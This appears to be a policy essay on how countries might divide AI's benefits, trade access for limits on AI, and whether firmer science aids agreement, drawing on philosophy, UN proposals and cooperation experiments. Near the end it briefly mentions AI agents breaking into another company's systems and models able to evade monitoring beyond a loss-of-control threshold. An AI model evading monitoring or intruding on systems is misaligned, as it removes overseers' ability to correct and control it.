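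The home state can argue that a government's first duty is to its citizens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel connect strict limits on inequality to the state's power to coerce. On this view, a government taxes and punishes its own people, so it owes them a justification that it does not owe to foreigners. David Miller instead stresses the moral importance of nationality. Brian Barry doubted that trade alone creates duties of fair play, and pointed out that the spice trade had not made East and West a single cooperative enterprise. Caney, in *Coercion, Justification and Inequality*, replied to Blake that principles of equality apply globally.

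A country can put its own citizens first and still owe something to foreigners. John Rawls rejected a global limit on inequality, but he thought that peoples had a duty to assist societies too poor or troubled to sustain decent institutions. The duty ends once those societies can sustain such institutions themselves. This duty supports a claim by a very poor country, but probably not one by Brazil or India.

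People who would benefit from a technology at home can find the case for national priority persuasive. *Exploring fair access to quantum computing* (2026) reports a survey of researchers about a quantum computer funded by the European Union. Over 95% thought its potential to promote public goods within the EU was important in deciding who should have access, while more than half thought its potential to reduce global inequality had little relevance. They reasoned that European taxpayers had paid for the machine and should benefit first. American taxpayers have a weaker claim of this kind to frontier AI because private companies paid for most of its development, although those companies also relied on public research. The American government can still tax the companies because it has jurisdiction over them. Countries where people only use AI would need something like the usage-based taxes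 that *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends to collect a share of the gains.

### Data, labour, minerals and power

Some countries ask for a share because they helped to make AI. The largest estimate of an unpaid contribution is for training text. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, without pausing to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, the text would typically have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. For three of the ten companies they examined, this cost exceeded a year's revenue.

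Kandpal and Raffel estimate the cost of replacing the text, which differs from what the text adds to a model. People wrote most of it for reasons other than training AI, and a developer might be able to leave out a large part without making the model noticeably worse. Payment by the word also wouldn't help poor countries much. At Kandpal and Raffel's rates, a billion words are worth about $2.1 million, so a country that supplied ten billion of the ten trillion words in a dataset could claim $21 million out of $21 billion. The largest payments would go to countries whose people write the most online, and the smallest to speakers of languages with little training data. Few web pages identify their authors in a way that would allow payment, so governments would probably have to collect the money on the authors' behalf.

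Workers in developing countries also label data for AI companies. *The Hidden Costs of AI* (2025) notes that many of these countries lack the infrastructure to build or govern the tools their people help to create. A developer can reply that it has already paid for this work, though it has not paid most of the people whose writing it copied. People may disagree about whether a wage of a dollar or two an hour is all the developer owes.

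The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which goes into data centres' backup batteries, according to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But minerals make up a tiny part of what AI costs, so Congo's contribution is very small by that measure. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the standard economic result that when an input's price rises by 1%, the cost of the final product rises by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If cobalt made up a thousandth of a data centre's cost, doubling its price would make the data centre only 0.1% more expensive.

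A supplier that accounts for a small share of the cost can still have a lot of bargaining power, because it can threaten to stop supplying. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. It began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Congo has less power over cobalt, because China refines 79% of the world's supply and battery makers can use cobalt-free designs. A country that can stop production could demand a share of AI's gains whether or not it deserves one.

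Countries that supply electricity are usually paid for it, and can tax the data centres that use it. Akimitsu reports that a new generator in the United States typically waits about five years to connect to the grid. Countries with spare power may therefore be able to ask for more than the normal price, at least until the American grid expands.

### A share for those exposed to the danger

People who contribute nothing to AI may still be in danger from it. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. If developers build machines far more intelligent than people, she will share the risk without having consented to it. Fairness therefore requires that she also share the benefits if things go well. The payment has to come from successful projects because nobody could compensate her for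 a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Exposure to AI's risks is the strongest ground for a universal claim, because it needs no evidence that a claimant is poor or has contributed anything. Developers may owe her a lot on this ground if the danger is large, but they owe her nothing on it if AI poses no serious danger.

Even if countries agreed on the probability of harm, they would still have to agree on how much to pay for the risk. Suppose people would accept 1% of a year's income in exchange for a certain risk of death. Someone earning $60,000 would receive $600, while someone earning $2,000 would receive $20. Paying both $600 would treat their lives as equally valuable, but it would cost developers far more. Bostrom and colleagues also warned that charging innovators for all the risks they create, without crediting them for benefits to others, could discourage useful work.

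Some people would not accept money as compensation for the risks of AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the danger from AI as a matter of the right to life, which supports a claim to protection through regulation. On this view, developers must exercise restraint even if they share the benefits, because they can't buy permission to endanger people.

### Dividing $100 billion among four countries

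Suppose four countries must divide $100 billion of income from AI. The poor country has 50 million people, 25 million of them in extreme poverty, and no AI industry. The mineral exporter has 100 million people, 70 million of them in extreme poverty. The middle-income country has 200 million people, 5 million of them in extreme poverty, and is building its own models. The leading state has 350 million people, none of them in extreme poverty. Its companies and workers supply 95% of the value that goes into AI. The middle-income country supplies 4% and the mineral exporter 1%.

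| Rule for dividing $100 billion | Poor country | Mineral exporter | Middle-income country | Leading state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per person | 7 | 14 | 29 | 50 |
| By number of people in extreme poverty | 25 | 70 | 5 | 0 |
| By value supplied | 0 | 1 | 4 | 95 |
| All to the developers' home state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Equal shares fit the claim from imposed risk if everyone faces the same danger and every life counts equally. They would also suit common ownership of the earth. Human rights support the division by poverty. Beneficence and the luck of birth support roughly the same division, though both would also give something to people who are poor but not desperate. The narrower form of the tree of knowledge argument, in which a larger contribution earns a larger return, supports payment for value supplied. The argument from economic justice would favour the countries that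 unfair rules have hurt, but gives no simple formula.

The mineral exporter would receive 70 times as much for its poverty as for its minerals. Its government might still prefer the claim based on minerals, which sounds less like a request for aid and would not shrink as the country grew richer. The poor country has nothing to sell, so it can argue only from need, fairness or risk.

The middle-income country does best under equal shares, but may care less about money than about open research and permission to build. The tree of knowledge argument supports its request for openness, but not where publishing a model would be dangerous. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest sharing the benefits of such models through services instead, which a country trying to become independent of foreign suppliers does not want. If the country's own companies reached the frontier, it would then have reason to defend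 the developer's right to a reward.

The leading state would receive half the money under equal shares, because its citizens face the danger too, but it would lose $50 billion compared with keeping everything. Its duty to its own citizens is a reason to resist. Each of the other governments has the same duty to its own citizens, and therefore the same reason to press for more, so this duty can't settle whose claim should prevail.

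### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could train smaller models with and without a country's text and measure how much worse the models without it perform. Engineers could find out how easily battery makers can replace cobalt, and auditors could estimate how much companies would have invested if they had expected to share more of their profits. Better evidence would rule out some exaggerated claims on both sides.

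The evidence on incentives is still thin. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculated how productive AI would have to be for AI income to fund payments to the public worth 11% of US output. If the government captured about 15% of that income, AI would need to be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation on the tasks that machines can do. At 33%, the figure fell to about 3.2, and larger shares reduced it by less. This suggests moderate sharing could achieve a lot. But the model assumes that people save and invest the same share of output however much the government takes, so it leaves out the fall in investment that developers warn about.

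Other questions would remain even if the evidence were complete. Suppose that an AI model worth 100 units needs chips, data, electricity and minerals, and would be worthless if any one of them were missing. Each supplier can truthfully claim that all 100 units depend on its contribution, so their claims add up to 400. An equal division would give each 25. But if the suppliers of cobalt and gallium were counted as two contributors instead of one, each of the five would get 20. Knowing exactly how the model was made would not show which way of counting is fair.

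Evidence cannot establish whether need matters more than contribution, or how far a government may favour its own citizens. These are disputes over values, but governments also have a financial interest in the answers, and few finance ministers are likely to argue for a principle that would cost their country $50 billion.

### Accepting the same deal for different reasons

Governments can agree on terms without agreeing on a principle, as long as each prefers the deal to no deal. Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people settle a practical question and set aside their disagreement about the reasons. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommended one between researchers who worry about AI's near-term effects and those who worry about its long-term effects, but they also cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example between states.

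Supporters of Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could agree on its wording without agreeing on the reasons for it. Latin American delegates championed the right to share in science because they thought economic development depended on it. The French jurist René Cassin supported it because he considered science part of humanity's common heritage.

In the same way, the four countries could accept, for different reasons, a programme that gave foreign hospitals free use of a leading AI model. The poor country could regard it as a human right and the mineral exporter as a return for its cobalt. The middle-income country might value the chance to train its own engineers. The leading state could call it aid, or a cheap way to win customers. If the programme promised a share of the gains to whichever countries fell behind, the leading state could also see it as insurance. Bostrom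 and colleagues thought insurance would appeal to countries while nobody knew who would build the most powerful AI. Americans now have less reason to want it, because three quarters of the largest systems' computing power is in the United States.

Stix and Maas warned that such agreements can be brittle. If the poor country's incomes rose, the leading state might end payments it regarded as aid, while the recipient still expected them as compensation for a continuing danger. The governments could avoid some of this trouble by specifying how much computing time the hospitals receive, who pays for it and what would end the programme. But they would then have to settle part of the argument they had hoped to avoid, because when the payments should stop depends on what they are for.

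Vague wording is easier to accept, but it may achieve very little. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights promises everyone a share in the benefits of science and protects those who create them, but it doesn't specify how to divide those benefits, so a government asking for free access to AI and a company refusing to provide it can both cite it.

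## Could sharing AI's benefits win agreement to limits?

A government that rejects every moral argument for sharing AI's gains might still share some of those gains to get something in return. For example, it could offer computing time, or the use of its companies' models, to countries that accept limits on AI. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) examined what countries could share and why. They thought sharing could help states strike bargains that reduce common risks, but expected it to be hard to carry out.

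### What countries could share, and why

Countries can share the inputs to AI (chips, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, or the income from AI. Each helps different people first. Free computing time helps engineers who can already build models, cheap access to a chatbot helps anyone with a phone and a connection, and money can pay for either of these or for unrelated needs such as roads. A single input may be little use without the others, since a laboratory with chips but no engineers can't train a model.

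Dennis and colleagues described three motives for sharing AI's benefits. The first two are to help the receiving country's economy grow and to help it develop and regulate technology without depending on foreigners. The third is the leading states' own interest. They might want other countries to adopt safety standards, rivals to feel less need to race, or better defences abroad against cyberattacks and epidemics that could cross borders. They might also want allies and customers.

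These motives can conflict. An American official who wants to keep Kenya from buying Chinese AI has a reason to tie the country to American suppliers, but Kenya's government may not want to be tied to any supplier. A programme can also serve a leader's interests without limiting AI. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the American export bank approved nearly $8 million in financing to help other countries buy American AI, which may have won some customers but was not meant to slow any country's AI development.

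### Who gives what, and who can take it back

If a country accepts a benefit and then breaks the agreement, the giver's main remedy is to withdraw the benefit. Some benefits are much easier to withdraw than others.

| Instrument | Who gives what | Likely condition | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute or credits | Governments or cloud companies give chips or computing time | Approved uses, perhaps with monitoring | Credits easily, delivered chips hardly |
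| Controlled model access | Developers let users reach a model on the developers' own servers | Rules on use, perhaps membership of a safety agreement | Yes, at any time |
| Open weights | Developers publish a model for anyone to run | At most a licence, which is hard to enforce | No |
| Income sharing | Companies or governments give part of their profits or taxes | Profits above a threshold, under the Windfall Clause | Future payments only |
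| Global Fund on AI | Governments, foundations and companies pay for grants to the least prepared countries | Progress in building AI capacity | Later instalments only |
| Market access | Members of an agreement sell each other chips or AI products | Certified compliance | Yes, by ending certification |

Gifts of compute have so far been small. Amazon offered $10 million in cloud credits and Anthropic $1 million in model access alongside an American government initiative, according to Tech.co's *Tech Giants Join US Government to Close AI Access Gap*. Divided among the 134 developing countries that negotiate together at the UN, Amazon's credits would come to about $75,000 each. Larger gifts could help enforce limits, because a cloud company can check whether a customer is using its computers to train a large model. A country that relied on such credits would find it hard to break a training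 cap in secret, which would be easier with its own chips.

Controlled access lets the country sharing AI adjust what it offers. Justen (2024) suggested in *Sharing the AI Windfall* that the United States could slow a model down, restrict it to a field such as healthcare, or provide one that was one to three generations old. Cheaper access would matter to poorer users. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription would take at least a fifth of average income in a low-income country. But the best open models are only months behind the most advanced ones, so a country that can run them would concede little in return for access to a model three generations old.

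When a developer publishes a model's weights, every country gets the model, including those that refused to sign an agreement. The developer could still use publication as a one-time reward, for example by promising to release a model once forty countries had ratified a treaty. But if one of the forty later broke the treaty, the developer could withhold only future models, and would have to withhold them from everyone.

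The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise by an AI company to donate part of its profits above a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of world output. Suppose the threshold is $1 trillion a year and the company promises half of anything above it. In a year when it made $1.4 trillion in profit, it would owe $200 billion. If the company sees only a 1% chance of such a year when it signs, the expected cost is $2 billion, but if that year comes, it will have a $200 billion incentive to look for a way out.

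OpenAI once had a similar rule, which capped investors' returns and assigned anything beyond the cap to a non-profit. According to Dennis and colleagues, the press was reporting by early 2025 that OpenAI planned to drop this arrangement to attract investors. The Windfall Clause also has a more basic limitation as a way to win restraint, because the company's payments depend only on its profits and a country could receive its share whatever it did about AI safety.

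### The Global Fund on AI

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out options for a fund in his report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He suggested an initial $1–3 billion to bring the least prepared countries up to a minimum level of skills, computing, data and models over two to four years. That would be $11–33 million each if divided among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable. Contributions would be voluntary, and one option was for technology companies to donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions.

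UN Geneva (2026) reported that Guterres named $3 billion as the target for the fund at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. UN India quoted him as saying this was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue. The South Centre was still asking governments to establish the fund that July.

Guterres's report used the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as a model for the AI fund. At its pledging summit in November 2025, the Global Fund had raised $11.4 billion of its $18 billion target, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Raises $11.4 Billion, Including $4.6 Billion From United States* (2025). As a rough guide, the AI fund would receive about $1.9 billion if it raised the same share of its target.

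Guterres's report suggested that the fund could release money as countries reached agreed milestones, so it could stop paying a country that made no progress. But the milestones would measure how much AI capacity a country had built. The fund would be paying countries to do more with AI, which is a reasonable aim for a development programme but has little to do with limits on AI.

### Trade as a reward

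Market access can reward compliance more directly. Robert Trager and colleagues, and separately Belfield, proposed certification plans that would restrict trade with countries that did not comply. Trager's 2023 plan suggested regulating training above 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Withholding advanced chips would require only a few companies to cooperate. Belfield counted one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control.

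However, Dennis and colleagues warned that a leading state could block trade that would otherwise have happened, then offer to unblock it in exchange for an agreement that preserved its lead. Suppose the United States waived its November 2026 licensing rule for countries that accepted a limit on AI. Malaysia would then have to accept a new limit to regain the chip access it had in October.

### When a transfer buys restraint

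A transfer is aid if the giver would make it whatever the receiver did about AI, and an exchange if the giver is paying for something the receiver could refuse. AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026) reported that the foundation had pledged $1 billion to widen access. That pledge may do a lot of good, but it looks like aid rather than a side payment for restraint.

Suppose a country would lose 5 units of value by accepting a limit on AI, and the leading states would gain 8 from its acceptance. Any payment between 5 and 8 would leave both sides better off. Now suppose the country has no advanced chips and little prospect of getting any. Its acceptance might be worth only 0.1 to the leading states. They could still give it 8 units out of duty or generosity, but they would get almost nothing in return. The Global Fund would go first to countries in this position,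 so those with the strongest claim based on need would usually have the least restraint to offer.

Benefits have to continue for as long as the limit does. If a limit costs a country 5 units every year, a single payment of 30 covers six years. After that, the country still has what it bought and has a reason to leave. Model access worth 6 units a year would give it a reason to stay. Benefits that the giver can't take back are better suited to acts that a country completes once, such as handing over smuggled chips.

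Some proposals link access and safety more loosely. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggested a common framework for testing frontier models, another for sharing compute, and a voluntary fund or credit scheme. Countries that mainly wanted compute could give the testing political support in return for compute paid for by countries that mainly wanted testing. This exchange could take place even if no country had to pass a test to receive computing time.

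### What developing countries could withhold

Minerals such as Congo's cobalt give most developing countries little bargaining power over AI. Data may give them more. If governments treated national data as a sovereign resource, as the South Centre wants, they could refuse it to foreign developers. Refusing would have little effect for web pages that developers have already copied, but more for new or private data such as hospital records.

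Access to its customers gives a country more leverage, because American and Chinese companies both want a share of growing markets and its government can threaten to buy from the other side. India could probably win lower prices or a local data centre this way, and Togo might win less. But the threat only affects which supplier a country uses, so neither the United States nor China would have to slow AI development to keep India as a customer, and both might speed up.

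Data-centre sites are more directly relevant to limits. If the United States and China capped training, a developer could try to escape the cap by moving its work to a country outside the agreement, so both countries would need host governments to promise to report large training runs. Malaysia and Brazil could bargain over this now, since companies already want to put advanced chips there. Their position would be weaker if the United States and China refused to supply the chips, because they would then have only land and electricity to offer.

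Developing countries also have voting power in the UN General Assembly, where their bloc of 134 holds more than two thirds of the 193 votes. However, Assembly resolutions can't force the US or China to stop training models, and the two governments could sign a treaty without the Assembly's approval. The bloc would have more power if the two governments wanted to place a new inspection agency within the UN, because its members could then help decide the agency's mandate and budget.

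Legitimacy is harder to value. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argued that the UN's advantage in AI diplomacy is that all countries can take part on formally equal terms, though this also makes substantial agreement harder. A government that had no part in writing a rule may be slower to admit inspectors or report a suspicious data centre. Its approval therefore matters to the leading AI countries mainly where they need its help to enforce the rule.

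### Needed now or later?

A first agreement to limit frontier AI could work without most developing countries. Belfield thought international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. The United States and China could restrain most of these companies, with help from chip-making economies such as Taiwan and the Netherlands.

An agreement would need to include more countries as training became cheaper. If the cost of training a dangerous model fell by two thirds each year, a $1 billion project would cost about $37 million three years later, which many governments could afford. A country about to build such a model would also ask for far more in return for accepting limits than one that might build it some day. This seems a good reason to bring every country into the agreement early.

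Early payment isn't necessarily cheaper, though. Suppose each of ten countries has a one-in-ten chance of being able to build such a model within a decade, and would gain 50 units from doing so. Each might sign now for 5 units, or 50 in total. If the leaders waited, on average one country would become able to build the model, and they could expect to pay it about 50. Signing early would give them time to set up inspections and would avoid a dangerous period before a late deal. But a country that had spent its 5 units and could now build the model would be tempted to break its promise for 50, so the leaders would probably have to pay again.

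### Could sharing spread the danger?

Some kinds of sharing would give more people access to dangerous tools. They could also help more developers build frontier models, and competition might lead those developers to spend less time on safety testing. Dennis and colleagues accepted that such harms could outweigh the benefits. They recommended starting with internet infrastructure and with AI applications for purposes such as healthcare and farming, which would be harder to misuse than a general-purpose model. Developers could keep their strongest models on their own servers and refuse dangerous requests.

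These precautions address much of the objection for a country that wants a diagnostic service. They don't help much with India, which wants to develop its own models, because the safest things to share are mostly those that give the receiver the least control. Money is a partial exception because it carries no dangerous capability itself and the receiver can decide how to use it, though it could be spent on chips.

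### Will the promises last?

A government that promises ten years of free computing time may lose the next election, and its successor may not keep the promise. The American pledge to the health fund fell from $6 billion in one round to $4.6 billion in the next. Rich countries have also had a UN target for decades to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues.

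Vaccine donors make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells investors bonds backed by those pledges. The vaccine programme gets the money immediately, and the donors repay the investors over time. Guterres's report said these bonds nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in its first five years, and suggested similar bonds for AI.

Paying up front with bonds would work well for aid, because a new government could not easily cancel money that had already arrived. In an exchange for restraint, however, the receiving country could take the money and stop complying. Justen suggested that the parties move in small, reversible steps and place valuable resources in escrow, which a country would lose if it broke the agreement. A third party could hold the bond proceeds in escrow and release some after each inspection, which would protect the receiver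 against a change of government in the giving country and the giver against cheating.

No such arrangement would help if AI eventually made one country strong enough to break any promise with few consequences. Other governments might refuse a deal just because they feared this. Justen considered this a formidable problem and did not offer a solution.

### Does access deepen dependence?

In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argued that the UN has two incompatible aims. Its experts warn that a few companies control AI, but the UN also wants countries to adopt AI quickly, which requires investment from those same companies. A country could build its own data centre with a domestic firm and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. McNeil warned that if the Global Fund accepted computing time, models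 and training from such companies, it could give countries more AI without giving them more control over it.

The criticism is strongest against gifts in kind. A ministry can spend a cash grant with any supplier, or on teaching its own engineers, but it can spend Amazon's credits only with Amazon. Guterres partly anticipated this problem in his report, where he favoured open and shared models that local developers could adapt and wanted to keep commercial interests from having too much influence over the fund. The chairs of the Geneva dialogue also called for countries to build capacity as well as gain access, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. McNeil wanted the UN to consider how to redistribute control over the infrastructure. A voluntary fund of $3 billion could hardly do that, because a single leading data centre costs more than twice as much.

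A country that leads in AI can enforce a limit by threatening to withdraw access to its models, but only if the other country would suffer without them. If that country followed the South Centre's advice and learned to manage on its own, the threat would no longer work. The two sides could compromise by letting an international body decide whether a country had broken the terms, and by requiring several months' notice before any withdrawal. Hospitals would then have time to switch to another model, but easier switching would also reduce what their government lost by breaking the agreement.

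### Sharing between rivals

Giving benefits to poor countries does nothing to settle the rivalry between the United States and China. Even if Kenya and Bangladesh accepted every proposed limit, the two leaders would be just as worried about each other. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, pointed out that this rivalry also influences how AI's benefits spread. It could easily undermine an attempt to trade benefits for limits. If Washington offered access only to countries that accepted limits, those countries could turn to China's WAICO, whose work priorities include no such limits. Competition might make both leaders more generous, but it would also give them a reason to ask for loyalty instead of restraint. The United States and China would probably have to agree on the conditions before they could use benefits to win limits from other countries.

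Countries racing to develop AI could also share its benefits with each other. The United States already gives other governments, including China's, satellite position data to prevent collisions. In AI, guaranteeing the loser a share of the winner's gains could make a race less intense. Suppose the winner would gain 100 units and the loser nothing. If the winner had to give the loser 30, it would keep 70, and the difference between winning and losing would fall from 100 to 40. Each side would then have less to gain by skipping a safety test.

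The effect of sharing depends on what is shared. Dennis and colleagues cited a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe in which sharing technology can make a race worse, because a laggard that gets closer to the leader has a better chance of winning and may try harder. Sharing income after the race would avoid this effect, but the loser would have to trust the winner to pay.

Justen distinguished benefit sharing from power sharing, which changes the balance of power between countries. China might not halt its most advanced AI work in return for money or for model access that Washington could cut off. It might insist on technology it could keep, or on a say in how the United States used its most powerful systems. Justen suggested that China could also stop its programme without dismantling it, so it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. That would make the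 offer safer for China, but Washington would give up some of its power for a halt that Beijing could end at any time.

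## Does firmer science make agreement easier?

How much a government would want in return for limiting AI depends partly on how dangerous it thinks AI is. Better science could therefore change what governments offer and accept, but scholars of earlier disputes disagree about whether it helps governments reach agreement.

### Experts who persuade and experts who arm both sides

The view that firmer science makes agreement easier owes much to Haas (1992). His *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal International Organization described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field. In his account, when a problem is too technical for ministers to know where their country's interests lie, they turn to these experts for advice. The experts explain what is at stake, propose remedies and take posts in ministries and international secretariats. As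 the same ideas reach several governments, those governments start to define their interests in similar ways, which makes it easier for them to coordinate. The issue includes case studies applying this account to nuclear arms control, whaling and the ozone layer.

Members of Haas's epistemic communities agree on facts, but they also share values and work towards a common policy. AI researchers who accept the same evidence can still disagree about whether to slow down. The UN's AI panel is not allowed to recommend policy, so it offers governments less than Haas's experts did. Haas also accepted that the distribution of power limits how far states follow expert advice. One contributor, G. John Ikenberry, found that experts on the economic settlement after the Second World War could agree only on matters that drew little political attention.

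Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, observed that disputes over climate, nuclear waste and genetically modified crops had often become more bitter as research accumulated. He blamed an "excess of objectivity", meaning that a complex problem yields so many sound findings that each side can honestly build a respectable case from them. In one of his examples, oceanographers wanted to send sound waves across the ocean to measure whether it was warming, and biologists feared the sound would harm whales. The National Research Council, asked to settle the matter, could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers read its report as permission to go ahead, and the biologists read it as support for their objections.

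Sarewitz also considered the 2000 American presidential election, in which the dispute was over a simple vote count. The official margin in Florida was 537 votes, but machines had rejected or failed to read more than 175,000 ballots, and an unofficial recount by the Miami Herald showed that either candidate could have won, depending on which marks counted as a vote. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days without establishing the true count, and most people accepted the result because they accepted the procedure. Sarewitz concluded that people have to settle conflicts over values politically before science can do much to help. The best-known proposals for an AI panel put fact-finding before politics.

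Haas's view implies that a respected panel should lead governments to see their interests in AI in similar ways, while Sarewitz's implies that each government will pick out the findings that suit it. Governments with different aims can already find support in the UN panel's work. One that wants limits can accurately cite the AI agents that broke into another company's systems, and one that wants faster adoption can just as accurately cite the Indian eye-screening programme.

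### Ten students and a disaster

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether people cooperate better when they know more about a danger. In a German laboratory, they put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student €11 to buy poker chips and €20 as a reserve against losses. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, a disaster cost each player €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, neither of which was binding.

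When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the other two, one player bought far fewer chips than promised. In a second version, the players knew the threshold but not the damage, which could be from €10 to €20, and all ten groups succeeded. In a third version, the damage was certain but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and all ten groups failed. Ten more groups failed when both were uncertain. Players facing an uncertain threshold proposed higher group totals, about 167 chips on average, but their groups bought fewer than 80.

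The incentives explain this. With a threshold of 150, a fair share is 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive. If the other nine players buy theirs, the tenth can save €5 by skipping the expensive ones, but loses €15.25 as a result. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so players gain when others buy it but lose by buying it themselves.

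In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the width of the range in which the threshold could lie. Their results for the exact threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results and probably come from the same groups, so the new evidence comes from the three intermediate ranges.

| Where the threshold could be | What one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that made themselves safe |
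|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

Six of the groups in the second row fell short of complete safety but still had at least a 30% chance of escaping disaster. In the third row, where the range was only ten chips wider, no group escaped. The theory predicts a sharp change of this kind. Cooperation can sustain itself as long as the range is no wider than

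X ÷ (c − b),

where X is each player's loss in a disaster, c is the cost of an expensive chip and b is what every chip earns each player regardless. With X = 15, c = 1 and b = 0.05, the widest workable range is 15.8 chips.

A group that knows exactly where the danger lies needs no inspectors or fines, because any member who cuts back on its contribution suffers for it. This is a strong argument for research. When the danger point is known only within a wide range, Barrett and Dannenberg recommended that governments create the penalty themselves, for example by restricting trade with countries that stay outside a treaty.

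But the students who failed agreed about the danger. They all knew that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, which is the kind of shared estimate that advocates of an AI panel want governments to have. They also had no obvious quarrel over shares, since all ten players had the same money and faced the same loss. They failed because each gained by leaving the expensive chips to others. Only a more precise estimate would have changed that, and a panel can agree on an estimate that is still imprecise.

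The finding that uncertainty about the damage does little harm also applies more narrowly than it seems to. A fair share of 15 chips cost a player €6 and earned back €0.75, for a net cost of €5.25, while the smallest possible loss from the disaster was €10. The players therefore knew the disaster was worth preventing, even though they didn't know how bad it would be. Some governments doubt that the damage from AI would be bad enough to be worth preventing.

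### When the warning comes halfway

Governments usually learn about a danger while they are already responding to it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a game that simulated this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. They played in groups of six for ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 a round into a common account. If the account held less than the threshold at the end, everyone in the group lost 90% of the money they had left.

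Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others heard at the start that it could be anything from $0 to $240. Before the sixth round, a third of these groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, another third that it lay between $108 and $132, and the rest learned nothing new.

| What the group knew | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
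| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning had no measurable effect. Players who received the sharper warning contributed significantly more than those who received none. The rise in their chance of safety, from 42% to 61%, is less certain, because with ten groups in each condition it could be due to luck. Hurlstone and colleagues thought a larger experiment would probably have confirmed it.

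Even the groups with the more precise warning were oddly careless. If each player had paid $22 in total, the group would have reached $132 and been safe wherever the threshold fell. Most groups aimed for about $120 instead, which saved each player $2 but left the group with a 50% chance of disaster. Only two of the ten groups reached $132.

Uncertainty did less damage here than in the German experiments, where groups facing the widest range had almost no chance of safety. This is partly because players who meet over several rounds can see who is paying and respond. The rules also explain part of the difference. Here the threshold could be as low as $0, so every dollar raised the chance of safety, and a group that paid in $101 had a 42% chance. In the German game, the first 100 chips did not improve a group's chance.

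### Does AI have a threshold that research could find?

Some of AI's harms have no threshold at which disaster begins. Sexualised deepfakes, for example, just do more damage as more people make them. Loss of control is more likely to have a threshold, because people might be able to correct or shut down every system up to some level of ability and none beyond it.

Researchers are unlikely to find such a point by measuring compute, because better algorithms keep lowering the amount a dangerous model needs. The compute limits in published treaty proposals differ by a factor of 10,000. Some of that spread comes from how cautious the drafters were rather than from different guesses about a single danger point. Still, the students stopped cooperating when the top of their range was only 14% above the bottom.

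A threshold in what models can do would be more stable. Laboratory trials could locate it fairly well for a narrow danger, such as a model enabling amateurs to make a pathogen. For loss of control, developers can test a model's ability to evade monitoring only after they have trained it, so they may not find the threshold until they have crossed it. Tests on weaker models give some warning, but the Australian results suggest that a vague warning would change little.

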